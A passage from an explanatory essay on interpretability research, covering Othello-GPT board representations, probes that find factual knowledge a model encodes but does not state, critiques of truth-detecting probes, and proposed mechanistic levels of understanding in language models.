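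The networks also tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to reproduce the whole board, the boards it got wrong often still had the correct legal moves. It seems to have learned as much of the board as its original task required. It therefore makes errors when asked for the whole board but almost none when asked only for legal moves.

### Facts a model encodes but does not state

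Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for unused knowledge of ordinary facts in *Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs*. They collected correct and incorrect answers to each question and scored every answer in two ways, by the probability the model gave it and by a probe trained on the model's activations. Their measure of knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer a scores higher than the incorrect answer b:

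$$K=\frac{\text{number of pairs with } s(a)>s(b)}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

Two correct and three incorrect answers form six pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and K is the share of pairs ranked correctly. If the output probabilities rank three pairs correctly and the probe ranks five, K is 0.5 by the model's outputs and 0.83 by its activations. Across three open models, K was on average 40 per cent higher when measured from activations than from outputs. In some cases the probe ranked every pair correctly, although the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

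On this evidence, even a thousand wrong answers don't prove that the information is absent from the model. But the probe was given the correct answer and only had to recognise it, whereas the model had to produce it. People, too, can immediately recognise names they couldn't recall. This difference between recognising and producing an answer is related to the failure in the Karpathy question, where a "known entity" signal helped to trigger a false answer even though the model could later name a paper he did co-write.

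Such information may not amount to knowledge or belief. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) examined probes meant to detect whether a model takes a sentence to be true. Probes that worked on ordinary statements often failed on negated ones. A probe might give a high score to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" because it has learned to detect familiar combinations of words. It would look accurate on positive statements without measuring belief.

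Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed that a representation of belief should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used by the model. Coherence requires that a sentence and its negation do not both count as true. For the model to use the representation, changing it must change what the model does. The Othello model's representation of the board meets this last requirement, at least for legal moves. A high score from a probe like the one in the hidden-facts study is not enough to show that a representation meets it, because the test requires changing the representation.

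### Grading understanding by mechanism

If answers alone cannot settle what a model understands, researchers could look at how it produces them, as Beckmann and Queloz (2025) propose in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They replace the yes-or-no question of whether a model understands with three levels of understanding.

Conceptual understanding requires a feature that connects different forms of the same thing, such as a drawing of a spider and the word "spider". A model has state-of-the-world understanding if it connects such features by facts and tracks changes, as Othello-GPT does with its board. Principled understanding requires a circuit that captures the rule behind many facts, so the model no longer has to memorise each one. By these standards, the original orbit network tracked positions but had not learned the principle of gravity.

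Beckmann and Queloz also stress that models often run several mechanisms in parallel. A model can have a sound method alongside shortcuts that give the same answer on most questions. An error may mean that a shortcut outweighed the sound method. That would give the idea of unused knowledge a precise meaning, because an investigator could in principle find both mechanisms and measure how much each contributed.

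The proposal depends on tools that are still unreliable. Even in networks with random weights, autoencoders find features that people can describe, so finding a feature for "panda" would not establish even the lowest level unless the network also used that feature. The proposal also will not satisfy everyone who denies that language models understand. Mitchell and Krakauer describe the argument that someone understands the word "tickle" by connecting it to a sensation, which a model trained on text has never had. Finding a circuit could not answer that objection. But most practical questions about errors do not depend on sensations, and the three levels at least specify what to look for when answering them.

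### What would count against each view

Researchers should reject the claim that a model never had a concept if they can restore the right answers without supplying them and the repair also works on new cases. For example, if an intervention developed on some of GPT-4o's failed poems also made it rhyme correctly in others, the ability to rhyme must already have been present in some form. More training on rhymes would not show this, because it could have taught the model something new.

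The claim that a model had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it is doubtful if the error remains after researchers remove every obstacle that the claim's defenders named. The claim fails if the model's earlier successes depended on a cue, as BERT's did on the word "not". A probe that finds the right information in the model would not support the claim if changing that information had no effect on any answer.

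Anyone who holds the third reading, that the model has a different concept, has to say what the concept is and use it to predict new errors. For example, the idea that an Othello network groups together boards with the same legal moves predicts which boards it will confuse. Frequent self-contradiction, like GPT-4o's, is evidence against this reading.

For the panda, an investigator could identify the features GoogLeNet uses to recognise ordinary pandas and check whether they are still active in the altered picture. If they are, and cancelling the other changes brings back the label "panda", GoogLeNet had the relevant knowledge and the attack overrode it. If those features also fail on ordinary pandas in unusual surroundings, Goodfellow and colleagues were probably right that GoogLeNet had only learned what usually goes with the label.
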